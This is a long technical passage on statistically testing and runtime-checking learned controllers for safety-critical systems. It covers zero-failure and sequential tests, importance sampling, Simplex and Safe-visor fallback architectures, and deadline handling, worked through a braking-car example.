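The last two columns answer a different question, namely what the failure probability is, to within a margin ε in either direction. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of failures in n runs differs from the true probability by ε or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²), so

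n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

This count grows with the square of 1/ε because the inequality must hold for every possible failure probability, including one half, where results vary most from sample to sample. It suits a controller that fails in a few per cent of runs, but the zero-failure rule needs far fewer runs for one that hardly ever fails.

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% multiplies the number of failure-free runs needed by only 4.6, while lowering p, the bound on the failure probability, by a factor of a thousand multiplies it by a thousand. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a failure-free test would have had at most a 5% chance. It does not mean that the controller is acceptable with probability 95%.

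### When a run fails

A single failure does not end the test, but it weakens the bound. The engineer now needs the value of p at which one failure or none would be a 5% coincidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n·p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

One failure in 3.0 million runs raises the bound from 1.0 to 1.6 in a million. To get it back to one in a million, the plan must allow for more runs from the beginning:

| Failures allowed | Runs needed for a bound of 10⁻⁶ | Time, one processor |
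|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 1.0 hours |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 1.6 hours |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 2.2 hours |
| 10 | 17.0 million | 5.9 hours |

The number of allowed failures must be fixed from the beginning. Suppose the engineer plans for no failures, sees one, and extends the test to 4.7 million runs. A controller that fails on average once in a million runs has a 5% chance of passing the first stage and a 2.6% chance of failing it but passing the extended test, so the total probability of wrongly accepting the controller is 7.6%. Each further extension raises this probability. If the developers retrain the network after a failure, the count of runs starts again from zero.

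### Stopping early

Sequential tests allow the engineer to look at the results after every run. The best known is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It compares two hypotheses, for instance that the braking controller fails with probability 10⁻³ (bad) or 10⁻⁴ (good), and tracks the ratio

L = probability of the results so far if the controller is bad / their probability if it is good.

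The likelihood ratio L starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 10, and each clean run multiplies it by 0.999/0.9999, which lowers it by about 0.09%. To keep the chances of wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting the controller at about 5% each, the engineer rejects it when L reaches 19 and accepts it when L falls to 1/19.

If there are no failures, L reaches 1/19 after 3,270 runs and the test accepts the controller. One failure adds 2,557 runs to that total, and two failures close together are enough to reject. A controller that fails in a tenth of its runs is therefore rejected after about 20 runs on average. For a controller that fails with probability 10⁻⁴, the sequential test needs about 4,000 runs on average, while a fixed-size test with the same error rates always needs about 6,300. The saving is largest for bad controllers. A perfect controller still needs thousands of clean runs,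 or billions if the bad hypothesis is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹.

Testing several controllers creates a similar problem. Suppose developers train 100 networks from different random weights, test each at 95% confidence, and keep one that passes. If every network's failure probability is exactly at the unacceptable limit, at least one will pass with probability 99.4%. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by dividing the permitted error among the policies. With 100 candidates, each gets δ = 0.0005, which raises the number of clean runs needed per candidate from 3.0/p to 7.6/p. If the number of candidates isn't known in advance, the first batch can use half of the permitted error, the second a quarter, and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%.

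### Why the number of state variables drops out

Neither formula contains the number of state variables, so showing that the twelve-variable drone fails in fewer than one run in a thousand takes the same 2,995 clean runs as for the car. A more complicated model does make each run slower. Memory use stays small because the computer stores only the current state and a tally. D'Argenio and colleagues note that sampling easily handles models with billions of states, which an exact method would have to explore. However, sampling cannot decide exactly whether the failure probability is below a threshold, and that exact problem is the one the hardness results apply to.

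Sampling works for deterministic loops too, if the starting state is drawn at random. It can find the fault that the grid of starts missed, in the contrived network that fails to brake near 19.005 m/s. Among starts drawn uniformly from the same region, 1.4 per cent lead to a collision, because cars that start slightly faster can slow into the faulty band. Random sampling therefore finds a failure after 71 runs on average, in less than a tenth of a second. But it would probably miss a band a million times narrower. If no sampled run fails, that only puts an upper limit on the share of bad starting states and doesn't show that there are none.

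### The failure rates that industries require

Whether these counts are affordable depends on the required failure rate.

| System | Required or proposed rate | Clean experience needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| commercial aircraft | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | 3 billion flight hours |
| continuous industrial control, strictest level | below 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour | 300 million hours |
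| autonomous cars, fatal accidents | 10⁻¹⁰ per mile | 30 billion miles |

The aircraft figure is the threshold for large-scale deployment given in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025). The industrial figure is the limit for safety integrity level 4 in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at this level, while stating that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

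The figure for cars is less settled. Zhao and colleagues use 10⁻¹⁰ per mile as an example of a likely target. A paper by He and colleagues instead cites a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population", which half of the respondents in a survey found acceptable. This figure measures public opinion, and converting it to a rate per mile requires assumptions about how much people drive. When Zhao and colleagues wrote, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles. Even with no fatal accidents, that distance would have supported an upper bound no lower than 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per mile, which is 1,500 times the example target.

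A limit on failures per hour can allow a higher failure probability per run when the simulated event is rare. Suppose a car needs an emergency stop once in 10,000 hours of driving. A limit of 10⁻⁹ collisions per hour from failed stops then allows a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per stop. Testing for that takes 300,000 runs without a failure, or about six minutes of simulation. These runs cover only the emergency stops. The same network must also avoid braking hard on an empty motorway in the other 9,999 hours, which requires a separate test.

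### Butler and Finelli's argument

The classic case against such tests dates from 1993. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no statistical method could show that software met the standards of civil aviation. Software doesn't wear out, so its faults are present from the start, but it receives random inputs and therefore fails at random times. If each input causes a failure with probability q and the software handles K inputs per hour, the chance of a failure within t hours is

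1 − (1 − q)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktq).

If the probability of failure in a ten-hour flight is 10⁻⁹, the average time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours. One test unit would run for over a million years on average before failing, and 10,000 units running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

The first of two proposed ways around this problem is to extrapolate from the rate at which programmers find and fix faults. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 with one fault removed to 0.0008 with six removed. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years of testing.

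The second was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let them vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two fail together on about three inputs in 10¹². But programmers may make the same mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Proving that coincident failures are rare enough takes as much testing as proving that the whole system is reliable. The same objection applies to three networks trained on the same data, perhaps more strongly.

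Butler and Finelli conceded that testing becomes feasible if a system receives inputs rarely and a test takes much less time than the system's normal operation. With one input per month and a tenth of a second per test, their example takes 16 days. They thought this of little use, since such slow systems are not usually real-time systems. An emergency-braking controller, however, is a real-time system that seldom has to act, and simulating a stop takes far less time than the stop itself. Three billion stops would take 237 years on a test track, but simulating them would take 43 days on one processor, or about an hour on a thousand. For a controller like this, faster computing has largely solved the problem of testing time that Butler and Finelli raised in 1993, but it does not establish that the simulator behaves like the road.

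The argument still holds for evidence from real operation. Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify are "relatively modest".

### Using what is already known

Another reply to Butler and Finelli is that engineers usually have some evidence before testing begins. They may have proved some properties of the network, or built a simple verified monitor around it. Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. When a test contains no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the choice of prior, which nobody can fully justify.

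The method of Zhao and colleagues, conservative Bayesian inference, asks for much less. The engineer states only a probability θ that the system already meets an ambitious goal g. The method then considers every prior distribution that agrees with this statement and uses the most pessimistic. If there are no failures, that distribution places probability θ exactly at g and the rest just above the required bound p. After n clean runs, the probability that the failure rate is at most p is therefore at least

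θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

With p = 10⁻⁹ and a goal a hundred times stricter, g = 10⁻¹¹, an engineer who starts with θ = 0.9 needs 755 million failure-free runs to reach a probability of 95%. That is about a quarter of the 3.0 billion required by the zero-failure rule. Starting from θ = 0.5 also takes about 3.0 billion runs, and a sceptic who starts with θ = 0.1 needs 5.2 billion.

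Prior knowledge helps only those who are already fairly confident, and they need a basis for that confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later turned out to have no safety faults. A conventional shutdown system may have decades of records, but learned controllers have almost none, so a high θ is easier to defend for the simple monitor than for the network. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too high to verify.

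### Making failures more frequent

Nearly all the runs in a test of a good controller are uneventful, and He and colleagues call the resulting shortage of informative data the "curse of rarity". Importance sampling deals with it by simulating dangerous disturbances more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. If a disturbance x has probability p(x) in reality and q(x) in the simulator, each failing run counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure:

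failure probability ≈ (1/n) · Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the failing runs.

The estimate is correct on average, provided that q(x) is above zero for every x that can cause a failure.

The slipping tyres provide a test case with a known answer, the probability of 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ that 13 or more slips occur in one stop. Estimating this to within 10 per cent by ordinary simulation takes about 7 × 10¹¹ runs, or 28 years. Now let the simulated tyres slip in each period with probability 0.1 instead of 0.01. About half of the runs then have at least 13 slips. A run with k slips has weight

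(0.01/0.1)ᵏ · (0.99/0.9)¹²⁵⁻ᵏ,

which is 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ for k = 13 and smaller for every larger k. About 2,500 runs now give the same accuracy, in three seconds. There is even a guarantee, because no run that counts can have a weight above 4.3 × 10⁻⁹. Hoeffding's inequality then puts the error after 2,500 runs below 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ with 95% confidence.

Raising the simulated slip probability too far can make the estimate worse. If the simulated tyres slip with probability 0.5, practically every run fails, with at least 13 slips and typically around 62. But runs with 13 or 14 slips, which make up nearly all of the true failure probability, essentially never appear. After a thousand runs, the estimate is almost certainly below 10⁻⁴⁰, when the right answer is 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

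A sampling distribution can also miss a kind of failure. Suppose the car also fails after a sensor fault that occurs in one run in a million, and the engineer makes slips more frequent but leaves the sensor fault rate unchanged. The 2,500 runs will contain no sensor fault with probability 99.75%. If they contain none, the estimate will be about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, with a narrow error margin because the margin reflects only the failures in the sample. The true failure probability is about 10⁻⁶, roughly 2,000 times higher. Running part of the test under the original distribution protects against this, but ruling out unknown kinds of failure that way takes 3/p runs without a failure, which is the number importance sampling was meant to avoid.

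For a car in traffic, nobody can pick a good sampling distribution by hand, because danger depends on what several other drivers do over many seconds. Feng and colleagues (*Nature*, 2023) trained neural networks to control the surrounding vehicles. The networks learn from records of ordinary driving when to make a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in, and the weights correct for how rarely real drivers do this. To make training possible, they removed the uneventful moments from the data. They claimed that tests of an automated vehicle became 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. At a factor of 100,000, 30,000 runs would do the work of three billion ordinary ones. These factors measure how quickly the estimate settles, so the tests could still miss kinds of failure that the networks never learned to provoke.

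Engineers can also extrapolate from near misses. He and colleagues describe a method based on extreme value theory, which concerns the largest values in a sample. For crashes, the method uses the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. A crash corresponds to a time below zero, so a curve fitted to the shortest observed times gives a crash probability even if no crash has occurred. He and colleagues warn that the theory's assumptions often fail in practice. The faulty braking network shows one way they can fail. Its good runs all stop metres short of the obstacle, and nothing in them indicates that at some speeds it doesn't brake at all.

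### How bad the failures are

A failure probability does not measure how severe the failures are. Two controllers may each hit the obstacle in one run out of a thousand, one at walking pace and the other at 15 m/s. Tail-risk measures, which come from finance, distinguish the two controllers. Let X be the loss in one run, such as the speed at impact, and let α be a small probability.

- Value-at-Risk is the smallest level that X exceeds with probability at most α.
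- Conditional Value-at-Risk is the average of X over the worst share α of the runs.
- Entropic Value-at-Risk is a still more cautious figure, which gives extreme losses exponentially growing weight.

*A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (Akella, Ahmadi and Ames, 2022) shows that the largest loss in N runs is an upper bound on the Value-at-Risk with confidence at least 1 − (1 − α)ᴺ. This is the zero-failure rule in another form, and it holds for any distribution and any number of state variables. In the paper's experiments with N = 5,000, the bound held in all 360 trials. For the braking car, the useful loss measures how close the car comes to the obstacle. If the closest of 2,995 simulated stops ends 80 centimetres short of the obstacle, we can say with 95% confidence that at most one stop in a thousand ends closer.

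The average loss needs one more ingredient, because a single unseen disaster could be arbitrarily bad. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures*, assume a known upper limit u on the loss. If M is the largest loss in N runs, then with the same confidence

average loss ≤ (1 − α)·M + α·u.

The car cannot hit the obstacle at more than 20 m/s. If none of 2,995 runs ends in a collision, M is zero, and the average impact speed is at most 0.001 × 20 = 0.02 m/s. The Conditional Value-at-Risk for the worst 1% of runs is then at most 0.02/0.01 = 2 m/s. For the worst 0.1%, the bound is 20 m/s, which is no lower than the maximum speed known before any simulation. The Entropic Value-at-Risk bound is about 15 m/s at the 1% level. Tail measures describe harm better than a failure probability does, but bounding them further into the tail takes more runs.

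### Bounds or proofs

He and colleagues (2025) argue that developers of robots and autonomous cars should prove that the failure probability over the real distribution of scenarios is below a threshold, then lower that threshold step by step. They call this provable probabilistic safety. Ordinary testing offers no such guarantee. They want developers to stop pursuing provable deterministic safety, which requires a proof that a system is safe in every scenario. No one has achieved this for a car in real traffic, because there are too many scenarios and the networks are too large.

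Under the proposal, developers would formally prove that every scenario in some region is safe and sample only outside it. If the proved region covers 99.9% of emergency stops, a total failure probability of 10⁻⁹ allows one of 10⁻⁶ in the remaining stops. Showing this takes 3 million failure-free runs instead of 3 billion, or an hour instead of 43 days. He and colleagues also require the bound to include the sampling error, the difference between the assumed and real distributions of scenarios, and the difference between simulated and real behaviour, although more runs reduce only the sampling error.

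Others hold that life-critical systems need more than statistics. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, write that such systems demand "rigorous formal mathematical validation procedures" and must be designed to make these procedures feasible. On this view, engineers should not use a controller that is too complicated to prove safe. The National Academies also find that learned components fall short of safety-critical standards partly because these components rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. The Academies call for verified accuracy throughout a system's operating conditions.

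Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone knows the distribution of scenarios. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ is an average over that distribution. If a deterministic network always fails at one unusual junction, the average may be tiny even though people who drive there daily face a high risk. The average is irrelevant if an attacker chooses the scenario. A proof covers both cases if its assumptions include them.

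But a worst-case proof also has to exclude some cases, such as stops with more than 12 slips, and only a probability can justify excluding them. Butler and Finelli, who had most reason to favour proof, admitted that no experiment could show that formal verification produces ultra-reliable software either. Proof over the whole region is feasible for a braking controller with two inputs, so sampling need only cover the cases excluded by the proof's assumptions. At present, only a statistical bound is available for a car that steers by camera, and a bound of 10⁻⁶ with a stated distribution is more useful than an unproved claim that the car never fails.

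## Fitting the check into the time the system allows

Simulating three million emergency stops takes an hour on one processor, which is acceptable before a car is sold. On the road, the car keeps moving while the check runs. At 20 m/s, it travels 0.4 metres in each 20-millisecond control period, so a check that delays braking by 100 milliseconds adds 2 metres to the stopping distance.

With the obstacle 30 metres ahead, the car has 5 metres to spare, so it still stops in time on a dry road. If the tyres slip with probability 0.01 in each period, however, the wait also raises the failure probability. A slip costs at most 0.4 metres, as much as one period of waiting, so each period of waiting leaves room for one slip fewer. In this table, the last column is the chance that more slips than the car can absorb occur in 125 periods:

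| Wait before full braking | Distance to spare | Slips the car can absorb | Failure probability at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.0 m | 12 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 60 ms | 3.8 m | 9 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 ms | 3.0 m | 7 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 120 ms | 2.6 m | 6 | 0.03% |
| 140 ms | 2.2 m | 5 | 0.17% |
| 240 ms | 0.2 m | 0 | 72% |

A 100-millisecond check raises the bound by a factor of nearly 80,000. The check makes the car safer only if it removes more risk than the delay adds.

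One noise-free run takes 1.25 milliseconds and fits easily into a control period. The 2,995 random runs that could show a failure probability below one in a thousand take 3.7 seconds if done one after another, which is longer than the stop itself. 375 processors could finish them in 10 milliseconds, each simulating up to eight runs. Showing a failure probability below one in a million in the same time would take about 375,000 processors.

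A check made while the system is running has to cover only the current state, as measured by the sensors, and the sensors' errors, not a whole region of possible starting states. Engineers can therefore work out beforehand whatever depends on all states or on rare events, such as a proof that an emergency manoeuvre works or a table of failure probabilities. The car's computer then needs to do only a short calculation for the current state. Engineers also have to find out beforehand the longest time that calculation can take.

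### A verified fallback controller

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe as a forerunner of their own. It pairs an unverified, high-performance controller with a simpler, verified one. Before deployment, engineers prove that the simple controller keeps the system safe from every state in a recovery region. A switching rule then works as follows in each control period:

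1. The network proposes an action.
2. The computer predicts the next state under that action.
3. If the predicted state lies in the recovery region, the system carries out the action.
4. Otherwise, the fallback controller acts instead.

A system that starts in the recovery region never leaves it, because the rule permits only actions that keep the system there and the fallback controller also keeps it there. This holds for any network, including one that is too large to verify or that acts at random.

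For the braking car on a dry road, the fallback controller brakes fully, and the recovery region contains the states in which the gap exceeds the stopping distance, v²/16. Predicting the next state and testing this condition takes only a few multiplications. If the network never brakes, the gap exceeds the stopping distance by 20 centimetres after twelve periods, and another period without braking would shorten the gap by 40. The rule therefore rejects the network's thirteenth action, and the fallback controller stops the car in time.

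The rule fails if it tests the current state instead of the predicted one. It then lets the thirteenth period pass without braking, and the car hits the obstacle at about 1.8 m/s despite full braking from then on. A delay between measurement and braking has the same effect. If the brakes respond 100 milliseconds after the measurement, the rule has to predict the state five periods further ahead or reserve another 2 metres.

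Ice also makes this rule switch too late. When the fallback controller takes over with 20 centimetres to spare, a single slip at more than 10 m/s causes a collision, and the chance of such a slip during the stop is about 47 per cent. The rule has to switch earlier, with enough margin for every delay and disturbance that can occur before the car stops.

With a large margin, the fallback controller takes over even when the network could have continued safely. Zhong and colleagues note that the original Simplex design uses elliptical recovery regions, which are usually very conservative. Later versions enlarge the region by computing which states the system can reach, but their fallback controller only keeps the system safe and no longer completes the task.

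### Filters that block or replace actions

An action filter, or shield, determines which actions are safe in the current state. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022), a survey of such methods, distinguishes filters that remove unsafe actions before the network chooses from filters that replace an unsafe choice afterwards.

Suppose the braking network chooses between decelerations of 0, 3, 6 and 8 m/s², and the car is travelling at 20 m/s with 20 centimetres to spare. Over the next period, the car would use up 40 centimetres with no braking, 25 at 3 m/s², 10 at 6 m/s² and none at 8 m/s². A filter that acts before the network chooses would remove the first two options, leaving 6 and 8. A filter that acts afterwards would replace a choice of 0 or 3, perhaps with 8. Filtering beforehand keeps the network's ranking of the safe actions, while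 filtering afterwards doesn't require access to the network's scores for each action.

Software can construct a shield from a model and a requirement in temporal logic. The software treats the problem as a game against the environment and permits every action after which the system can still avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. If chance makes this guarantee impossible, a probabilistic shield computes how likely the system is to meet the requirement after each action and blocks actions for which that probability is below a threshold.

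Computing all this in advance requires a table with an entry for every reachable state and action. For the braking car, a grid of 100 by 100 cells and four actions needs 40,000 entries, but a table for the twelve-variable drone would be far too large to store. Könighofer and colleagues describe a shield that avoids this table. Between decisions, it models the next few steps and analyses only the actions that the system may soon face. However, its computing time has no upper limit, so it suits systems that can safely pause for an answer, which may include a warehouse robot but not a car at 20 m/s.

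For systems with continuous states, no algorithm can construct the most permissive filter in every case. Practical filters therefore also block some safe actions. Könighofer and colleagues cite as an example filters based on a simple class of barrier functions, which are easy to compute but overly cautious.

Such a filter can prevent the system from doing its job. A reserve of 5 metres is sensible for a car travelling at 20 m/s on ice. At 1 m/s, a slip carries the car only 2 centimetres further, but a filter with a fixed reserve would stop the car 5 metres behind every obstacle, so it could never park. A filter that assumes the tyres may slip in every period would not let the car move at all. Neither car would collide, so a test that counts only collisions would miss the problem. The engineer should also measure how often the system completes its task, and can then reduce the reserve at low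 speeds or accept a small, stated failure probability.

### Safe-visor and the remaining failure probability

The Safe-visor design by Zhong and colleagues lets the engineer set η, the highest acceptable probability that a run breaks its requirement. A supervisor checks each action from the unverified controller. If it rejects the action, a fallback called the safety advisor supplies another.

Most of the computation takes place before deployment. The engineer divides the states into cells and calculates the probabilities of moving between them. A program then works backwards from the last step to find the safest action for each cell and the probability of failure even with the safest actions. The result is a lookup table for the advisor. The engineer also has to prove that, in each step, the outputs of the cell model and the real system stay within a distance ε of each other, except with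 probability at most δ.

In operation, the supervisor first checks whether the model could still follow the real system after the proposed action. If so, it estimates the failure probability for the whole run, assuming that it accepts this action and that the advisor controls every later step:

estimate = 1 − s₁ · s₂ · … · sₖ · (1 − r).

Here s₁ to sₖ are lower bounds on the probability that each of the k earlier steps would stay safe, given the action taken, and r is the failure probability from now on. The bounds and r both include an allowance for δ. The supervisor accepts the action if the estimate is at most η.

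Suppose η is 0.001 and the product of the earlier terms is 0.9996, so the run has already used 0.0004 of its permitted failure probability. The supervisor accepts an action with r = 0.0005, which brings the estimate to about 0.0009, but rejects one with r = 0.0007, which brings it to about 0.0011.

Earlier risks count against η even if nothing went wrong, because η applies to the whole run. If each step had a fresh allowance of 0.001, a run of 125 steps could fail with a probability of almost 12 per cent.

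For the braking car with η = 0.001, the bounds in the first table would let the network wait six periods. A seventh would raise the bound to 0.17 per cent, so the supervisor would start braking. The dry-road rule allowed twelve periods.

Zhong and colleagues tested the design on two systems, with 100,000 simulated runs each. In the first, one car follows another at a prescribed distance, with η = 0.1. The controller picked its actions at random and, on its own, met the requirement in 55.87 per cent of runs. The supervisor kept the failure probability within the limit but accepted only 27.27 per cent of the controller's actions, so the advisor was in control most of the time.

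The second system was an electric motor that had to keep its speed and current within limits for seven minutes, with a control period of 20 milliseconds and η = 0.001. On its own, a controller trained by reinforcement learning broke the requirement in every run. With Safe-visor, all runs met the requirement, although the supervisor accepted 84.73 per cent of the controller's actions. The target speed was close to the lower limit for 2,500 of the 21,000 steps, and many of the rejections probably occurred then.

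The supervisor took 0.38 milliseconds on average in the motor test, less than 2 per cent of the control period. A finer grid improves the guarantee but takes longer to use:

| Cells for the motor's states | Distance ε between model and system | Average time per check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.50 | 0.24 ms |
| 40 × 40 | 0.11 | 0.38 ms |
| 60 × 60 | 0.08 | 0.50 ms |

A check that uses probabilities can therefore be faster than one simulated run of the braking car, if the failure probabilities are already in a table. These times are averages on a desktop computer with a 3.8 GHz processor. The numbers of cells and possible inputs limit the number of operations, but the averages do not show how long the slowest check took.

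The table can be too large to build. If the three state variables of the two-car system were divided into a million cells, storing the transition probabilities would take about 149,000 gigabytes. Zhong and colleagues first replaced the system with an approximate model that has one state variable. This model needed 101 states and 1.55 megabytes, but its output could differ from the real system's by up to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 10.

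A guarantee has to include such errors. An earlier version of the design, in *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo, 2019), did not account for the error from dividing states into cells, so only experiments could support its claimed failure probability. Because even the best fallback controller becomes more likely to fail as the time horizon grows, the paper also limited the design to the longest horizon over which that controller stayed within the permitted failure probability from every safe cell.

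### One-step conditions with a long-term guarantee

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, reduce the runtime check to a single inequality. Let F be the probability that the system stays safe for the next T seconds from its current state. The engineer can define F for the existing controller or for the best possible one. The method applies to systems with continuous random noise in which the action has a linear effect on the motion. In operation, each action u must satisfy

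average rate of change of F under u ≥ −α · (F − (1 − ε)),

where ε is now the permitted failure probability and α is a positive constant. For example, let ε = 0.1 and α = 1 per second. If F is 0.95, it may fall by at most 0.05 per second on average. At 0.9 it may not fall, and at 0.85 it must rise by at least 0.05 per second.

The left side has the form A + B·u, where A and B depend on the slope and curvature of F at the current state. Suppose A is −0.3, B is 0.1 and F is 0.95. The condition is then −0.3 + 0.1u ≥ −0.05, so u must be at least 2.5. If the network proposes 1, the filter outputs 2.5, the nearest permitted action. With several inputs, finding the nearest permitted action is a small optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. The filter uses nothing from the network except its output, so the network can be any size.

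Wang and colleagues prove that if F starts above 1 − ε and every action meets the condition, the average of F over all possible runs never falls below 1 − ε. If the average dropped to 1 − ε, the condition would keep it from falling further. So at any moment, the system has a probability of at least 1 − ε of staying safe for the next T seconds under the controller assumed in the definition of F.

This guarantee applies to an average, and an average of 0.9 is possible even if one run in ten has reached a state from which failure is certain. The guarantee also covers only T seconds at a time, so the failure probability over a much longer journey may exceed ε.

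Computing F takes the most work, but this happens before deployment. Wang and colleagues estimate F either from simulated runs (10,000 per estimate in their experiments) or by working backwards from the last step. They say the runtime effort is then comparable to that of barrier methods for deterministic systems, but they report no execution times. The theorem assumes the exact value of F, so any error in the estimate also affects the guarantee.

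Their simulations compare this condition with three others that cover only the immediate future. In one test, a state that starts at 3 must stay above 1 despite strong noise, and the controller always takes the riskiest action that the condition being tested permits. The new condition kept the average of F near its target of 0.9, while the others let it fall well below.

In another test, the controller loses all influence once the state falls to 1.5, and the state then drifts into the unsafe region. The three other methods ended with a safe probability of zero, because they reacted only to the distance from the unsafe region. Similarly, the braking car can no longer stop in time once the gap falls below v²/16.

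In this second test, the new method kept the average of F near 0.8, below the 0.9 required for ε = 0.1. The theorem requires F to change smoothly and to start above 0.9, and the abrupt loss of control may have violated one of these conditions. An engineer would have to check both conditions before relying on the guarantee.

### When the software is late

A runtime check can also fail by finishing too late. Engineers traditionally look for the worst-case execution time, an upper limit on how long a program can run. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues explain in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* why this limit is hard to find. Modern processors keep recently used data in fast memory and overlap their instructions, so a program that usually finishes quickly can occasionally take far longer. A safe limit may be so high that the processor is idle most of the time, but if engineers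 set it lower, a run may occasionally exceed it.

A ReLU network of fixed size performs the same multiplications for every input, so its running time depends mainly on the hardware and the other programs running on it. The running time of a check that splits regions until its bounds are tight enough is less predictable, because some states need many more splits than others. Suppose such a check usually takes 2 milliseconds but exceeds the 20-millisecond control period once in a thousand runs. A car that makes a control decision every 20 milliseconds makes 180,000 in an hour, so about 180 of them would be late.

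One way to remove small variations in timing is to always apply an action at the start of the next period, even if the computer finishes early. The braking car then responds one period later and travels 40 centimetres further, but a calculation that takes 2 milliseconds has the same effect on the car as one that takes 19. Because the timing is fixed again, a single simulation that includes the delay can check a known start on a dry road.

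If the calculation takes longer than a whole period, the system needs a rule for what to do in the meantime. Xu and colleagues describe two common rules: repeat the last action, or set the input to zero. Repeating the last action is harmless if the car is already braking fully. But if the obstacle has just appeared, the car was not braking, and it travels another 40 centimetres with each missed deadline. If the input is set to zero, the car does not brake in either case. Braking fully after every missed deadline would protect the car from the obstacle, but it would also cause about 180 unnecessary jolts per hour on an empty road.

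The system must also either stop the late calculation and start the next one on time, or let it finish and skip the next one. Stopping it frees the processor, but a state that is slow to check may then never be fully checked.

Because some missed deadlines are harmless, engineers can limit how many are allowed. A weakly hard constraint requires a program to meet at least m of any k consecutive deadlines. Suppose a car brakes fully on a dry road but releases the brakes after each missed deadline. The constraint "at least 113 of any 125" permits at most twelve misses during the stop. The worst case is the same as waiting twelve periods before braking, and the car still stops in time.

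The engineer still has to show that the software meets the constraint. An average of one missed deadline in a hundred doesn't show this, because an overloaded processor can miss many deadlines in a row. Thirteen or more misses in 125 periods would be very rare if misses were independent, but an overload of 0.26 seconds is enough to cause thirteen.

For other controllers, the worst pattern of misses may be hard to guess. *Checking Scheduling-induced Violations of Control Safety Properties*, by Yeolekar, Metta and colleagues, presents an automatic search for it. The method describes the controller, the physical process and all the programs sharing the processor in one logical formula, initially omitting some scheduling rules. A solver then looks for a starting state and a pattern of delays that together break the requirement. If the pattern could not occur, for example because two programs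 would run on the processor at once, the method adds a rule that excludes it and searches again. The search ends when it finds a real failure or proves that none exists within the chosen number of steps.

Yeolekar and colleagues describe a model racing car that hits an obstacle only for some patterns of missed deadlines and some starting states. Testing the controller and the schedule separately would probably not reveal this failure. Their method covers linear controllers on a single processor, with programs that run to the end without interruption. A neural network would add its many activation patterns to the formula, so the search would probably take much longer.

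If a check's running time has no known upper limit, the system can treat a late answer as a rejection. When the check hasn't finished by the end of the control period, a timer switches control to the fallback controller. This works only if the fallback action is ready in time, which is easy for full braking because it needs no calculation. A slow check then causes unnecessary braking instead of a collision. If this happens too often, the engineer has to simplify the check, use a faster processor or lengthen the control period. Doubling the period to 40 milliseconds gives the check more time, but the car then travels 80 centimetres between decisions.

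## Bounding risk when the model is incomplete

Runtime checks and the proofs and simulations that engineers run beforehand all rely on a model, so their results apply to the real plant only if it behaves like the model. The braking model assumes that full braking slows the car by 8 m/s², so even a correct proof based on it doesn't cover a car with weaker brakes. If worn brakes slow the car by only 6.5 m/s², it needs 20²/13 = 30.8 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and it hits the obstacle 30 metres ahead at about 3 m/s.

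### How much a model error can change the failure probability

In a random loop, an engineer can measure a model's error by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. If the modelled tyres slip with probability 0.01 in each period and the real ones with probability 0.012, the distance is 0.002. Let ε be the largest such distance over all states.

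To see how far the failure probability can be off after T steps, imagine running the model and the real car side by side from the same state, with one random number between 0 and 1 deciding both next steps. Both cars slip if the number is below 0.01, and both grip if it is above 0.012. Only a number in between separates them. A pairing like this exists for any two distributions, so the two runs separate with probability at most ε in each step and at most Tε over T steps. Until they separate, either both have failed or neither has. Therefore

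|true failure probability − computed failure probability| ≤ Tε.

No smaller bound holds in general. If the model omits an outcome that occurs with probability ε at every step and always causes a crash, the computed risk is too low by almost exactly Tε when Tε is small.

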